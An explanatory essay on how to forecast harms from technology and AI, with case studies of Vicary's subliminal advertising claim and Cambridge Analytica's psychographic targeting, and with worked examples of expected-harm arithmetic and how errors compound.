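# Overestimated technology threats and what they teach about forecasting harms from AI

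## What a forecast of technological harm claims

A harm forecast is a prediction that a technology will cause a stated harm, of a stated size, by a stated date. In 1957 the market researcher James Vicary said that flashing words on a cinema screen too briefly to notice had increased sales of popcorn and cola, and many Americans came to fear that subliminal advertising could steer them against their will. In 2018 news that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the Facebook data of tens of millions of people spread the fear that campaigns could swing elections by psychographic targeting, which means tailoring messages to each voter's inferred personality traits. Before the elections of 2024 and 2026, officials and commentators warned that voters would fall for deepfakes, which are AI-made images, video or sound that show real people doing or saying things they did not. Sexual deepfakes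 drew less early alarm, but UNICEF now estimates that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their pictures turned into sexual fakes in one year.

Nobody has shown harm on the feared scale in the first three cases, while the fourth exceeded most expectations. A reader needs to know what each forecaster predicted, and where the prediction went wrong, before concluding either that warnings about technology are mostly hysteria or that experts always miss the real danger.

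### The chain from tool to harm

Engineers were taking feared outcomes apart long before anyone worried about AI. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which estimated the chance of a catastrophic reactor failure by splitting it into smaller events, giving each a probability and combining the results. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, take that study as an inspiration for work on AI, with a warning: reactor engineers can list most of the ways a plant might fail, and nobody can yet do that for a general-purpose system in open-ended use. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) starts from a definition that Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick gave in 1981, in which a risk is a scenario together with its likelihood and its consequences. For a new technology the scenario is a chain, and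 every link has to hold:

1. The tool works.
2. It beats the tools that people already have.
3. Someone uses it to do harm.
4. It reaches people.
5. It changes what happens to them, in ordinary life as well as in a trial.
6. Defenders do not stop it.

Suppose someone invents a machine that forges signatures, and people fear a wave of theft by forged check. For that fear to come true, the machine has to produce convincing signatures, and those signatures have to get more checks paid than a thief's own handwriting would. Thieves also have to want the machine and have stolen checks to write on, and the banks' alerts have to miss the payments.

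A laboratory test can show whether the first link holds but provides little evidence about the fourth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, notes that getting content to people often costs more than making it. A tool that makes content almost free to produce may therefore barely increase its users' audience.

Forecasters most easily skip the second link because it requires them to study the old technology as well as the new. The baseline is the harm that would occur with existing tools, and the added effect is the harm with the new technology minus that baseline. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), which examines AI models that anyone can download, notes that such models can provide accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but so can the public internet. The paper reviewed seven earlier analyses of how people might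 misuse the models. Four of them, on targeted scam emails, hacking, disinformation and biological weapons, offered no evidence of added risk. Those four may still be right about the danger, but a reader could not learn from them how much of it was new.

### Expected harm as a product

Expected harm is the average harm over all the ways things could go, each weighted by its probability. For a tool that acts on people one at a time, it is roughly a product:

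$$\text{expected harm} = \text{people reached} \times \text{added effect per person} \times \text{harm per effect}$$

"People reached" covers the links about use, reach and defense. "Added effect per person" covers whether the tool works, whether it works better than older tools and whether it changes outcomes outside the laboratory. "Harm per effect" is the loss from each effect, measured in dollars, injuries or votes. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use a similar formula for cyberattacks. They multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each attacker makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. They estimate these quantities for attackers without AI, then for attackers with it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) also uses expected harm as the basic quantity for AI misuse and separates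 baseline harm from the harm AI adds.

In a numerical example of the signature machine, about 2,000 forgers each target 50 account holders a year. Bank alerts stop 60% of these 100,000 attempts, so 40,000 people are reached. Because tellers hardly look at signatures, banks pay 90% of the remaining forged checks without the machine and 93% with it. The average loss is $2,000.

$$40{,}000 \times (0.93 - 0.90) \times \$2{,}000 = \$2.4 \text{ million}$$

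The same arithmetic gives a baseline of $72 million, so a machine that fools every handwriting expert in the country raises losses by about 3%.

The short formula assumes that the new tool leaves the number of people reached unchanged, which is sometimes badly wrong. If the machine made forgery so easy that 2,000 more people took it up, total losses would roughly double, to about $149 million, even though each forged check would be no more likely to succeed. The forecaster then has to calculate the whole product with and without the tool and take the difference. Murray and colleagues separate attackers from attempts because AI may bring in new offenders or let existing ones work faster, and the evidence for the two is different.

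### How errors multiply

The signature example multiplies five factors: the number of forgers, the targets per forger, the share of attempts that get past the alerts, the added effect, and the loss per theft. Suppose a worried forecaster guesses twice the true value for each factor. None of the guesses looks wild, but together they make the forecast 32 times too high (2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2), giving $76.8 million instead of the true $2.4 million.

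The arithmetic comes from *The Perils of Prudence*, a 1986 article by Nichols and Zeckhauser on how American agencies estimated the danger of cancer-causing chemicals. The agencies' calculation was also a chain: how much of the chemical escapes, how many people are exposed to it, and how much risk each unit of exposure carries. At each step the assessors preferred the more cautious assumption. To estimate the "maximum individual risk" from a pollutant, they assumed a person who spends an entire life outdoors at the most polluted spot. They usually ignored the chance that people would protect themselves, for instance by buying bottled water after learning that a well was contaminated. For one dry-cleaning fluid, analysts tried only two values for each of three factors, and the highest risk estimate was 35,000 times the lowest.

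*A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994) describes how cautious assumptions compound when a risk estimate is the product of several factors. If an analyst who wants a margin of safety gives each factor a value that the truth has only a 5% chance of exceeding, the true risk has a much smaller chance of exceeding the product. With five independent factors, equally uncertain and bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, that chance is roughly 1 in 8,500, so the estimate is almost certainly too high.

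Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, but errors that share a cause, such as a rule of caution or a wish to get attention, can push the estimate too low as well as too high. If all five factors are half their true values, the estimate is a thirty-second of the truth. The AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls one version of this the multiple-stage fallacy. He gives the example of the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave Trump a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. After Trump had cleared four, his chance of clearing the last two was 25% by Silver's numbers and 74% according to prediction markets.

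Yudkowsky argues that part of the mistake was to judge the later stages without learning from the earlier ones. A candidate who has won four contests, for example, is probably stronger than anyone thought. He adds that people forget alternative routes to the same outcome and avoid probabilities near 100%, so anyone can make any event look unlikely by listing enough stages. Yudkowsky had also attacked Jeff Kaufman's estimates about cryonics. Kaufman replied that those estimates were already conditional, and asked for more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. Another commenter, who had taken part in a large forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters broke questions into stages all the time.

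Kaufman's side has the stronger case on method, but Yudkowsky's warning applies with some force to forecasts of harm. Criminals who have already made a tool work, and made money with it, will look for a way around the next obstacle. Forecasters should multiply the chances that each link holds given that all the earlier ones did.

Forecasters can catch a bad factor by checking their estimates against the baseline or by seeking outside review. The worried forecaster's figures for forgers, targets, alerts and losses imply that check forgery already costs more than $1.1 billion a year, but the banks recorded $72 million. In a test of outside review, Murray and colleagues secretly altered three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, and the expert objected to all three. This result offers only limited encouragement because it comes from a single reviewer in a field with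 good records.

### Endpoint, size and date

"The fear was overblown" sounds like a finding. It compares two quantities, though, and people who say it have often fixed neither.

Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, predicted in 2007 that the iPhone would not get "any significant market share." The remark appears on lists of the worst technology forecasts ever made. Shortform's *The Challenge of Measuring Forecast Accuracy* points out that whether he was wrong depends on which market is meant, because the iPhone had 42% of American smartphones but 6% of all mobile phones worldwide. These two market shares are different endpoints, the outcomes that someone measures to decide whether the harm (or here, the success) occurred.

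Forecasts about deepfakes in elections have a worse version of the same problem. They might predict the number of fakes online, the share of voters who see one, the number of votes changed, or who wins. The number of fakes could rise a hundredfold in a year without changing who wins. A critic who counts changed votes and an alarmed official who counts fakes can both be right without addressing each other's claims.

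Even professionals can use the same words to mean very different probabilities. In 1951 American intelligence analysts reported that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility." Sherman Kent, who worked on the estimate, had odds of about 65% in mind. According to a passage from the book *Superforecasting* reproduced by Econlib (2015), Kent asked the other members of the team what they had meant by the phrase they had all agreed to, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. No attack came, but the wording was too vague for anyone to say how wrong the estimate had been. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock (2015) reports that people take "could" and "might" to mean anything from about 10% to about 85%, so a pundit who writes that a technology could wreck an election takes almost no risk of being wrong.

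A forecast without a date has a similar problem, because it can never be proved wrong. Numbers help with both problems. Murray and colleagues argue that if a risk model predicts ten times the baseline damage and the yearly totals stay flat, its builders know they have to review it. They could not tell this from a prediction that damage will rise "significantly."

Even when a forecast's endpoint, size and date are fixed, a miss still has to be explained. A missed threat is a harm that proved much larger than the forecasts made at the time. If the harm stayed small, the warning may have been a false alarm, meaning the harm would have stayed small even if nobody had acted, or it may have been an averted harm, which stayed small because people acted on the warning. If the banks had stopped relying on signatures as soon as they heard of the machine, losses might have stayed as flat as if thieves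 had never bought one. The totals alone therefore can't distinguish a false alarm from an averted harm. That requires evidence about what people did and what happened in places where they did nothing.

Forecasts that state probabilities can also be judged by their calibration, which is how closely the probabilities match the frequency of events. About one in five of the events to which a forecaster gives 20% should happen. Someone who gives 20% to each of fifty possible harms and sees ten of them occur is perfectly calibrated, even though the other forty did not happen. A single year without the harm therefore does not refute a forecast of 20%, though it counts heavily against a forecast of 95%. A warning can also be reasonable when the probability is low. A 5% chance of a billion-dollar loss is an expected loss of $50 million, which may justify spending money on prevention.

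### Forecasts of capability and forecasts of harm

A capability forecast predicts what a system will be able to do. It covers the first link of the chain and perhaps part of the second, but people treat it as a forecast of harm, partly because capability is much easier to test than harm.

Suppose two people make predictions about the signature machine in 2026. An engineer predicts that by the end of 2028 a $300 device will forge signatures that document examiners cannot tell from real ones. A columnist reads this and predicts that losses from forged checks will double by the same date. At the end of 2028, examiners do no better than chance, so the engineer was right. But losses have risen only from $72 million to $74.4 million. The columnist assumed that thieves had been limited by their skill at forging signatures, when the hard part had always been stealing the check.

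AI companies face a version of the columnist's problem. Their safety frameworks mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, and Murray and colleagues object that capabilities are only the source of a risk and do not measure it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a system will be in the real world, which it calls an "evaluation gap".

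A forecaster who waits for an impressive capability may also overlook the harm from a crude one that many people want to use. By 2020, a bot on the messaging service Telegram had used face-swapping and other rudimentary methods to make more than 100,000 sexualized images of women, according to *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*.

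## Subliminal advertising: whether the effect existed

On September 12, 1957, James Vicary told reporters in New York that he had hidden advertisements in films at a cinema in Fort Lee, New Jersey. He said he had used a tachistoscope, a projector that can flash an image too briefly for anyone to notice, to show "eat popcorn" and "drink Coca-Cola" over the picture for six weeks. According to Vicary, a message flashed every five seconds for 1/3,000 of a second, 45,699 people attended the screenings, and sales rose 57.5% for popcorn and 18.1% for Coca-Cola. Messaris (2013), in *How to Make Money from Subliminal Advertising and Motivation Research*, takes these details from Charles Acland's history of the affair.

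Vicary never published the study, although advertisers and psychologists kept asking for it. *Advertising, Subliminal*, an encyclopedia entry by the marketing scholar Joel Saegert, lists the gaps in Vicary's account. Vicary reported no control group of moviegoers who had not seen the flashes. He also gave no sales figures from comparable weeks, so a hot summer or a film that drew teenagers could have produced the whole increase. Nor did he say whether the extra sales came from regular customers buying more, Pepsi drinkers switching to Coke, or people who never bought snacks starting to, and only the last of these comes close to what the public feared.

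### The reaction

An editorial in *The Nation* called subliminal advertising the most alarming discovery since the Gatling gun. Norman Cousins opened an editorial in the *Saturday Review* with "Welcome to 1984," and asked why a device that could sell popcorn could not also sell politicians or destroy a reputation. Within a year, according to Fairleigh Dickinson University's magazine, Aldous Huxley was imagining dictators who would install subliminal projectors in schools and hospitals. The predictions had grown from higher snack sales to the end of free elections, with no new evidence to support them.

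By November 1957 about 20 members of Congress had written to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, about subliminal advertising. By January 1958 the three big television networks had banned the technique. In February Representative Wright of Texas introduced a bill to punish offenders with a $5,000 fine and 30 days in jail, according to Television Digest (1958).

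Marsha Appel, a former research director at the American advertising agencies' trade association, writes in *Of Sex and Ice Cubes* that no US law forbade subliminal advertising, though a station that knowingly aired it could have trouble renewing its license. The FCC did not issue a formal policy statement until 1974, when it called the technique deceptive and "contrary to the public interest." Some retellings, such as Mind Power News' *Subliminal Advertising May Work After All* (2009), overstate the US restrictions by saying that Britain, Australia and the United States all outlawed the practice.

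### What happened when people tried it

In November 1957 the trade magazine Broadcasting Telecasting checked in Washington and New York and found no television station that had used the method. Later that month, its article *New Subliminal Era Slips In While Audience Not Looking* reported that WTWO, a station in Bangor, Maine, had been sending invisible messages for two months.

The station's president, Murray Carpenter, wanted to know whether the flashes would bring in more mail. During half of the station's film programs, a panel reading "WRITE W-TWO" appeared in one of every 250 frames, or about once every 11 seconds. The other half ran without it, which made this a better experiment than Vicary's. When the magazine asked about results, Carpenter said, "There's no 'feel' yet." He gave no letter counts, so the test could have missed a small effect, but it should have detected a jump of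 57.5%.

Vicary demonstrated the technique in Washington on January 13, 1958, for the FCC and some members of Congress. His company flashed "eat popcorn" and then "fight polio" during a short film. No observer saw a flash, according to Motion Picture Daily's *FCC Shown Subliminal* (1958). The messages stayed on screen for a twentieth of a second, 150 times as long as the ones he claimed to have used in Fort Lee. Appel writes that one senator joked about wanting a hot dog.

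A month later, about 300 broadcasters and advertising people in San Francisco watched a film with a repeated hidden message for Coca-Cola and then tried to guess the product. Their most common answers were Chrysler and Wrigley's gum, and none named Coca-Cola. *Television Digest* joked about the rest of the questionnaire, in which 32 people said they felt thirsty, 52 anxious and 7 "sexy." No second audience watched the film without the message, so the 32 reports of thirst don't show that the message had an effect. The wrong guesses don't rule out persuasion either, since a message could in principle sway people who can't name the product.

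The Canadian Broadcasting Corporation ran the cleanest of these early trials, because it asked viewers for an action that was easy to count. During a Sunday evening program in early 1958, it flashed "phone now" several hundred times. *Advertising Age* reported that nobody phoned. When the broadcaster asked viewers to guess the message, hundreds wrote in and none got it right. Many said the program had made them hungry or thirsty, presumably because they had read about the popcorn claim.

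### The admission, and whether there was ever a test

In 1962 Vicary told *Advertising Age* that the amount of data he had collected was "too small to be meaningful," as Discover's *Whatever Happened to . . . Subliminal Advertising?* reports. He added that all he had accomplished was to put a new word into common usage.

Later writers overstated what Vicary admitted. Appel says he admitted fabricating the results. The podcast Skeptoid goes further, saying that after a controlled repeat for the Psychological Corporation, a testing company, showed no rise in sales, Vicary revealed that he had never conducted the original experiment. His quoted words support neither version, since he said only that he had too little data.

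The other evidence conflicts. The cinema's manager told *Motion Picture Daily* that the test had had no impact on sales, according to a BBC investigation summarized by B&T, an Australian advertising magazine. If so, some kind of test did take place. But Stuart Rogers, who was a psychology student on Long Island in 1957, recalled in a 1992 article that he had gone to Fort Lee and found a theater too small for the crowds Vicary had claimed, with a manager who denied that any test had taken place. Vicary's attendance figure gives the point about size some support, because 45,699 people in six weeks is almost 1,100 a day, and Acland suspects that the number was a "wild estimate." However, Rogers was writing 35 years later, and he gave the length of the flash as 1/60,000 of a second, while the reports from 1957 give 1/3,000.

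So a projector may or may not have run in Fort Lee. Either way, Vicary had no evidence that it sold anything.

### What laboratories found

The idea that people can register things they do not notice predates Vicary. Psychologists had been studying it since the late nineteenth century, and their usual method today is masked priming. The experimenter flashes a word (the prime) for a few hundredths of a second and immediately covers it with a pattern or a row of letters (the mask), which stops the participant from consciously seeing it. The participant then has to classify a second word. People tend to respond a little faster if the two words are related, as when "nurse" follows a hidden "doctor."

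Experimenters can check that the prime was invisible by asking participants afterwards to pick it out from two options. If they are right only half the time, they were guessing. This check is a weak point of the whole field, because a few participants who glimpsed the word can make it seem that unseen words had an effect.

The basic finding has held up, but the effect is small. Fairleigh Dickinson University's magazine quotes Norman Dixon, who wrote an extensive review of the research, as saying he had seen no "shred of valid published evidence" for brainwashing or mind control. Anthony Greenwald of the University of Washington describes unconscious thought as "a pretty dumb but fast processor" that scans what comes in and directs attention. In experiments his group published in 1996, the influence of a hidden word faded within about a tenth of a second, too soon to affect what a moviegoer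 buys at the popcorn counter.

Greenwald and colleagues had already tested subliminal audiotapes, which companies sold in the 1980s. The tapes played music or the sound of surf with inaudible messages that were supposed to improve memory or self-esteem. In a trial published in 1991, the researchers gave volunteers these tapes for about a month but switched half the labels, so that some people who thought they had a memory tape were listening to a self-esteem tape. Neither the volunteers nor the staff who tested them knew which tape each person had. The hidden messages made no difference to memory or self-esteem. Many volunteers still believed they had improved in the way the label promised, which explains how customers could be satisfied with tapes that had no effect.

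Charles Trappey's 1996 meta-analysis of experiments on subliminal advertising found a correlation of about 0.06 between hidden messages and what people chose. Saegert calls this negligible, since the messages accounted for less than 1% of the variation in choices. That slightly understates the effect, which would be worth a lot to a soft-drink company. If half of all participants chose a certain drink, a correlation of 0.06 would mean that about 53% of those who got the message chose it, compared with 47% of those who did not.

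The better reason for doubt is that the positive results did not replicate. In 1970 Del Hawkins reported that subliminal stimuli affected people's drives and brand preferences, and other writers cited the paper for years. Hawkins and Sharon Beatty failed to reproduce the result in 1989, and the claim was withdrawn. Saegert knew of no successful replication of any such finding in a setting that resembled advertising.

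### The thirst experiments

Two later teams did find an effect. Strahan, Spencer and Zanna (2002), in *Subliminal priming and persuasion*, flashed words related to thirst at volunteers. The words led thirsty people to drink more and made an advertisement for a thirst-quenching drink more persuasive to them, but had no effect on people who had just had a drink. A third study found a similar pattern with sadness, among people who expected to meet somebody afterwards.

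In *Beyond Vicary's fantasies*, Karremans, Stroebe and Claus (2006) tested whether subliminal messages could influence the choice of a brand, rather than thirst in general. In their first experiment, 61 volunteers counted the small b's in strings of capital Bs, while the name Lipton Ice flashed by unseen for some of them. They then chose between Lipton Ice and Spa Rood, a mineral water that the researchers considered equally well known and refreshing. Those shown the name chose Lipton Ice more often, but only if they were thirsty. The second experiment gave the same result.

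Subliminal flashes influence choices only under narrow conditions. The person must already need the product and be sitting at a screen, about to choose, and the brand must not be too famous. The researchers thought that the flashes worked by bringing a name to mind more easily, so they expected no effect for a brand like Coca-Cola, as the BBC's *Does subliminal advertising actually work?* explains. Coca-Cola, which Vicary had picked, was therefore very poorly suited to his method.

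A warning also seems to weaken the effect. The British Psychological Society describes a 2013 experiment by Thijs Verwijmeren and colleagues in which people who knew about the hidden messages resisted them, although the researchers could not tell how long this resistance would last in everyday life. Bermeitinger et al. extended the brand result from thirst to tiredness, and again the effect appeared only in people with the matching need. Replication attempts have been less successful. One pair of experiments on a drink brand found a hint of an effect among 230 people, but when the researchers repeated the test on 146 people they had made as thirsty as they could, the flashes did not change what anyone chose.

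Suppose the effect is real and a cinema holds 1,000 people. If 300 are thirsty, 100 of those have no favorite drink, and the flashes sway one in ten of that group, the advertiser sells ten more bottles, mostly to people who would have bought another drink anyway. These numbers are invented, but with any plausible ones, a few thirsty people would change brands and nobody would act against their will.

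Even a subliminal message that works might not beat an ordinary advertisement. Messaris points out that researchers have compared subliminal messages with no message, but have neglected to compare them with the same message in plain sight. The closest thing to that comparison is a television test that Melvin DeFleur and Robert Petranoff published in 1959. The hidden messages had no visible effect on sales. In another week the station ran conventional commercials, designed to be as noticeable as possible, and sales rose by 282%.

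Epley, Savitsky and Kachelski (1999) argued in *What every skeptic should know about subliminal persuasion* that unseen stimuli can affect attitudes, preferences and even behavior, and that skeptics who denied this had ignored good research. They were right about effects in the laboratory, and later experiments on thirst gave them some support. But the popcorn story requires an effect that lasts through a two-hour film and a walk to the lobby, and no experiment has shown one lasting nearly that long.

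### What a careful forecaster could have known in 1957

Most of this evidence was not yet available to people judging the claim in December 1957. The Canadian test was still weeks away. The first substantial review by psychologists, from the University of Michigan, came out in the summer of 1958. It dismissed the Fort Lee test as "vague and uncontrolled," Scientific American reported at the time.

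A careful forecaster could still have found good reasons to doubt the effect. The only evidence that it increased sales came from Vicary, who was selling the device and would not show his data. Carpenter's test in Bangor, the only independent trial in print, had so far found no effect. Ordinary television also could not show the advertisement that people feared, because an American set took a thirtieth of a second to draw one picture, 100 times as long as Vicary's flash. A single frame of film lasts a twenty-fourth of a second, and viewers often notice a flicker at that length. Carpenter's own engineer said he could sometimes catch the message. Messaris concludes that American audiences have probably never seen truly subliminal advertising since Vicary's day.

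People in advertising saw the commercial weakness too. Walter Weir, an agency executive, asked in *Subliminal Projection*, a column of December 16, 1957, why any business would buy a weak signal when a strong one cost the same. He also quoted a market researcher who said advertisers already put thousands of barely noticed messages in front of people every day and spent their careers trying to get them noticed.

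None of this justified a probability of zero. Unseen stimuli did have effects in the laboratory, and in 1957 nobody knew how large those effects could be. A forecaster might reasonably have given Vicary's sales figures a few percent chance of being roughly right, and given subliminal advertising a far lower chance of swinging an election, because that also required every later step in the argument to hold. The forecaster could also have proposed a test to settle the question. The cinema could toss a coin each evening to decide whether to run the flashes, then compare popcorn sales per customer on nights with and without them. Six weeks would have been more than enough to detect a 57.5% increase.

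The fear of subliminal advertising was a false alarm. The bans might have prevented a harm, but the evidence from places without a ban is good enough to rule that out. The Bangor station and the Canadian broadcaster aired hidden messages, and companies sold the self-help tapes freely for years, but the harm did not appear in those cases either.

### The legal afterlife

European lawmakers have kept two bans on subliminal techniques, and the two are very different. The directive that governs television and online video simply forbids such techniques in advertising, whether or not they work. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, in force for this purpose since February 2025, is much narrower. It forbids companies to sell or use an AI system if all of the following are true:

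1. The system uses subliminal techniques "beyond a person's consciousness," or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behavior materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. People therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. That decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

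Violators face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An AI system that flashed "eat popcorn" and actually raised sales by 57.5% would probably be legal under this clause, because buying popcorn does not cause significant harm.

Supporters of such a ban can argue that it has almost no downside, since no honest advertiser needs hidden messages, and that people may object to secret influence even when it barely works. They can add that the old technical limits are disappearing. The act's preamble mentions virtual reality and brain-machine interfaces, and software, unlike a cinema projector, can try thousands of variations on each user. The experiments so far do not rule out that this would work better.

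Critics have a good argument that a ban on subliminal techniques is hard to enforce. To punish the use of one, a regulator has to show that it changed a decision and that harm followed or was likely, which researchers have failed to show since 1957. The term is also ambiguous. Messaris notes that some psychologists count a stimulus as subliminal if people merely fail to pay attention to it, and product placement and background music might meet that definition. A law that lists subliminal techniques first among forbidden practices may also persuade the public that they work.

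Given the evidence, the subliminal wording will probably apply to nobody, though it is a precaution with little downside. The rest of the first condition, which covers manipulative and deceptive techniques, matters more. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal covered subliminal techniques but not manipulative or deceptive ones in general, which legislators added later. Someone who loses their savings because a chatbot was built to lie to them can rely on that addition without proving anything about the unconscious mind.

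## Psychographic targeting: whether a new tool beat the old ones

Nobody could show that Vicary's flashes sold anything. Psychographic targeting has more evidence behind it, since people do seem to prefer advertisements that suit their personality. The dispute is mostly about whether targeting by personality persuades more people than the methods campaigns already had.

### What Cambridge Analytica said it did

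Cambridge Analytica was the brand name of SCL, a group of companies that worked on political campaigns. In 2016, as Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) recount in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, its chief executive, Alexander Nix, was promoting its success at moving voters from one candidate to another by exploiting their psychological vulnerabilities. The method had five steps:

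1. Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University, offered Facebook users a personality quiz through an app. About 300,000 people used it.
2. The app collected those users' "likes," meaning the pages and posts they had marked as favorites. It also collected data about their friends, unless the friends had blocked such sharing.
3. Kogan worked out which likes went with which personality traits, then predicted the traits of friends who had never taken the quiz.
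4. His company matched the predictions by name, birth date and location to SCL's existing records, which eventually gave SCL data on about 30 million American voters.
5. SCL's software sorted the voters into groups of similar people, so that a campaign could send each group its own advertisements.

A campaign for gun rights, for example, might show a burglar to anxious voters and a family hunting trip to traditional ones.

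### What the regulator found

The details of these steps come from a letter that Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, or ICO (2020), sent to Parliament that October. Its investigators had examined 42 computers, 700 terabytes of data and more than 300,000 documents to reconstruct the company's methods. Most of what they found was ordinary. SCL had downloaded free software libraries of standard prediction algorithms, tried various settings and kept whichever predicted best. The ICO saw no proprietary technology in this.

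SCL claimed in its marketing material to have "over 5,000 data points per individual on 230 million adult Americans," which the ICO thought may have been an exaggeration. Evidence from September 2015 suggests that the company held about 50 data points each on 160 million people from voter files, but only 10 each on 30 million people from psychographic inventories. The psychographic data, which was the new element, covered less than a fifth as many people as the voter files.

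The models had some success in predicting the attributes of people whose data was used to build them. The ICO judged that their accuracy with anyone new was "likely much lower." This is common, because a model can learn quirks of its original sample that do not hold elsewhere. Internal messages showed that some of SCL's staff doubted the predictions, and there seemed to be concern about the difference between the company's public claims and its actual work.

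The ICO found that the company took no part in the Brexit referendum beyond some early inquiries about data from UKIP, an anti-EU party. Kogan's data could not have helped the Leave campaign, because the files he passed to SCL covered American voters. Many accounts nevertheless give the company a role, including Simchon and colleagues, who write that it was involved in the Vote Leave campaign. The confusion may come from AggregateIQ, a Canadian firm that had built software for SCL and placed Facebook ads for Vote Leave using Facebook's standard tools.

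The inquiry doesn't show whether the method changed votes in the United States, because the investigators did not try to measure its effect on voters. They wanted to know how the company had handled personal data and whether others could repeat the method. Several senior figures refused interviews, and the investigators could not determine whether any particular campaign had used Kogan's data, or which parts of it. Their judgment about accuracy was an inference, and they gave no error rate.

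The misuse of personal data did happen. Facebook estimated that the app had collected data on up to 87 million people, nearly all of whom had never opened the quiz. Kogan's company sold data from the app, or predictions made from it, to SCL. Investigators later found some of the data in private Gmail accounts. In 2017 Nix signed a certificate saying that SCL had destroyed all of it, though his staff were unsure how well the deletion had worked. Facebook paid a £500,000 penalty, and Nix was disqualified from serving as a company director for seven years. A forecaster who had predicted harm to privacy would have been right about Cambridge Analytica, but there is no comparable evidence that it changed votes.

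### Advertisements matched to personality

The best-known evidence for the method comes from consumer products. In *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) ran three campaigns on Facebook. Advertisers could not select Facebook users by personality, so the researchers used likes as a proxy. From a database of people who had taken a personality test and shared their likes, they picked likes typical of extraverts, such as "Making People Laugh," and of introverts, such as "Stargate," then aimed ads at users associated with those likes.

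Researchers wrote some ads for a British beauty retailer to appeal to extraverted women and others to appeal to introverted women, then showed both kinds to both groups. The ads reached 3.1 million people and led to 390 purchases. Women who saw ads that matched their personality were no more likely to click than the others, but they were 1.54 times as likely to buy. Matched ads produced 15.1 purchases per 100,000 people reached, compared with 9.8 for mismatched ads. Michal Kosinski, one of the researchers, said in an article from Stanford Graduate School of Business that such targeting was "effective as a tool of digital mass persuasion."

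Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected in 2018 that Facebook's software, rather than random assignment, had decided who saw which ad. An advertiser chooses an audience, but the platform's software shows each ad to the members of that audience it expects to respond. If the software sent the extraverted ads to extraverts who shopped a lot, purchases would rise even if matching ads to personality had no effect. *New paper on using A-B tests for academic research* (2024) explains that platforms' own testing tools have the same flaw because they show different ads to different kinds of users. *A/B Testing Caution*, a summary of work by Michael Braun and Eric Schwartz, adds that this can distort both the size and the direction of a result.

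Matz and colleagues found that their result held after they adjusted for age, but they could not adjust for all the data the software had. MSI's *Research Recaps* describes 15 American ad experiments at Facebook in which researchers compared such statistical adjustments with randomization. The adjustments overestimated how well the ads worked, and in half of the experiments every method was off by a factor of three.

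The figure of 1.54 compares matched ads with mismatched ones, so even with perfect randomization it would not measure the gain over ordinary advertising. An advertiser who knows nothing about personality would find the ads that sell best overall and show them to everybody. In the beauty campaign, the ads for introverts sold best, with 13.6 purchases per 100,000 people across both groups. Matching beat that by 11%, compared with 54% over mismatched ads. The whole 11% came from the extraverts, who made 117 purchases after seeing their own ads and 90 after seeing the introverts' ads, a difference small enough that chance could explain it.

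Poor predictions would soon wipe out an advantage of 11%. On these figures, if a campaign sorted people less accurately than the researchers did and showed 29% of them the ads meant for the other personality type, it would do no better than one that showed everyone the ads for introverts.

The second campaign, for a crossword app, is stronger evidence for using a single ad. The researchers matched ads to "openness to experience," a trait of people who like novelty and ideas. Matched ads led to 1.31 times as many installations as mismatched ones. But the ad for people low in openness did best in both groups, so showing it to everyone would have worked at least as well as matching. Even among people high in openness, 0.54% of those who saw that ad installed the app, compared with 0.48% of those who saw the ad written for them.

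In the third campaign, the researchers replaced a puzzle game's loud standard ad ("Ready? FIRE!") with a calmer one, because the game's existing audience was mostly introverted. Of the people reached, 0.37% installed the game, up from 0.32% with the standard ad. But everyone in the new group saw the same calmer ad, so the researchers had only written one better ad for an audience they knew.

Matz and colleagues reasonably call their estimates conservative, because they approximated each person's personality from a single like, and a full profile might sort people better. Later researchers avoided this problem by asking participants about themselves directly.

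### Targeting against the best single message

Targeting can beat a single message only if different people respond best to different messages. Jacobs-Harukawa (2021), in *Does Microtargeting Work?*, notes that political scientists have consistently found the effects of political ads to be small and uniform, which leaves little for targeting to exploit.

Ben Tappin and colleagues tested this in a 2022 experiment, described by MIT News in *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. They first recruited more than 23,000 people and showed most of them video ads about an immigration bill or a universal basic income, to learn which ads worked best overall and which worked best for whom. Then they divided more than 5,000 new participants into groups. One group saw the ad that had done best overall, another saw an ad picked at random, and a third saw ads that a model had chosen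 based on one to four of each person's characteristics. A control group saw no ad.

Targeting by one characteristic, such as party, was up to 70% more persuasive than the best single ad. Adding more characteristics, such as age and moral values, did not make the ads more persuasive. The advantage of targeting differed a lot between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment on a less common kind of campaign. Targeting can work, but based on these results, a campaign that already knows a voter's party has little reason to buy a psychological profile. David Rand, one of the researchers, said of targeting, "it's clearly not mind control." He also pointed out that a company selling widgets learns at once who bought one, while a campaign rarely finds out whose vote it changed, which makes political targeting much harder to improve.

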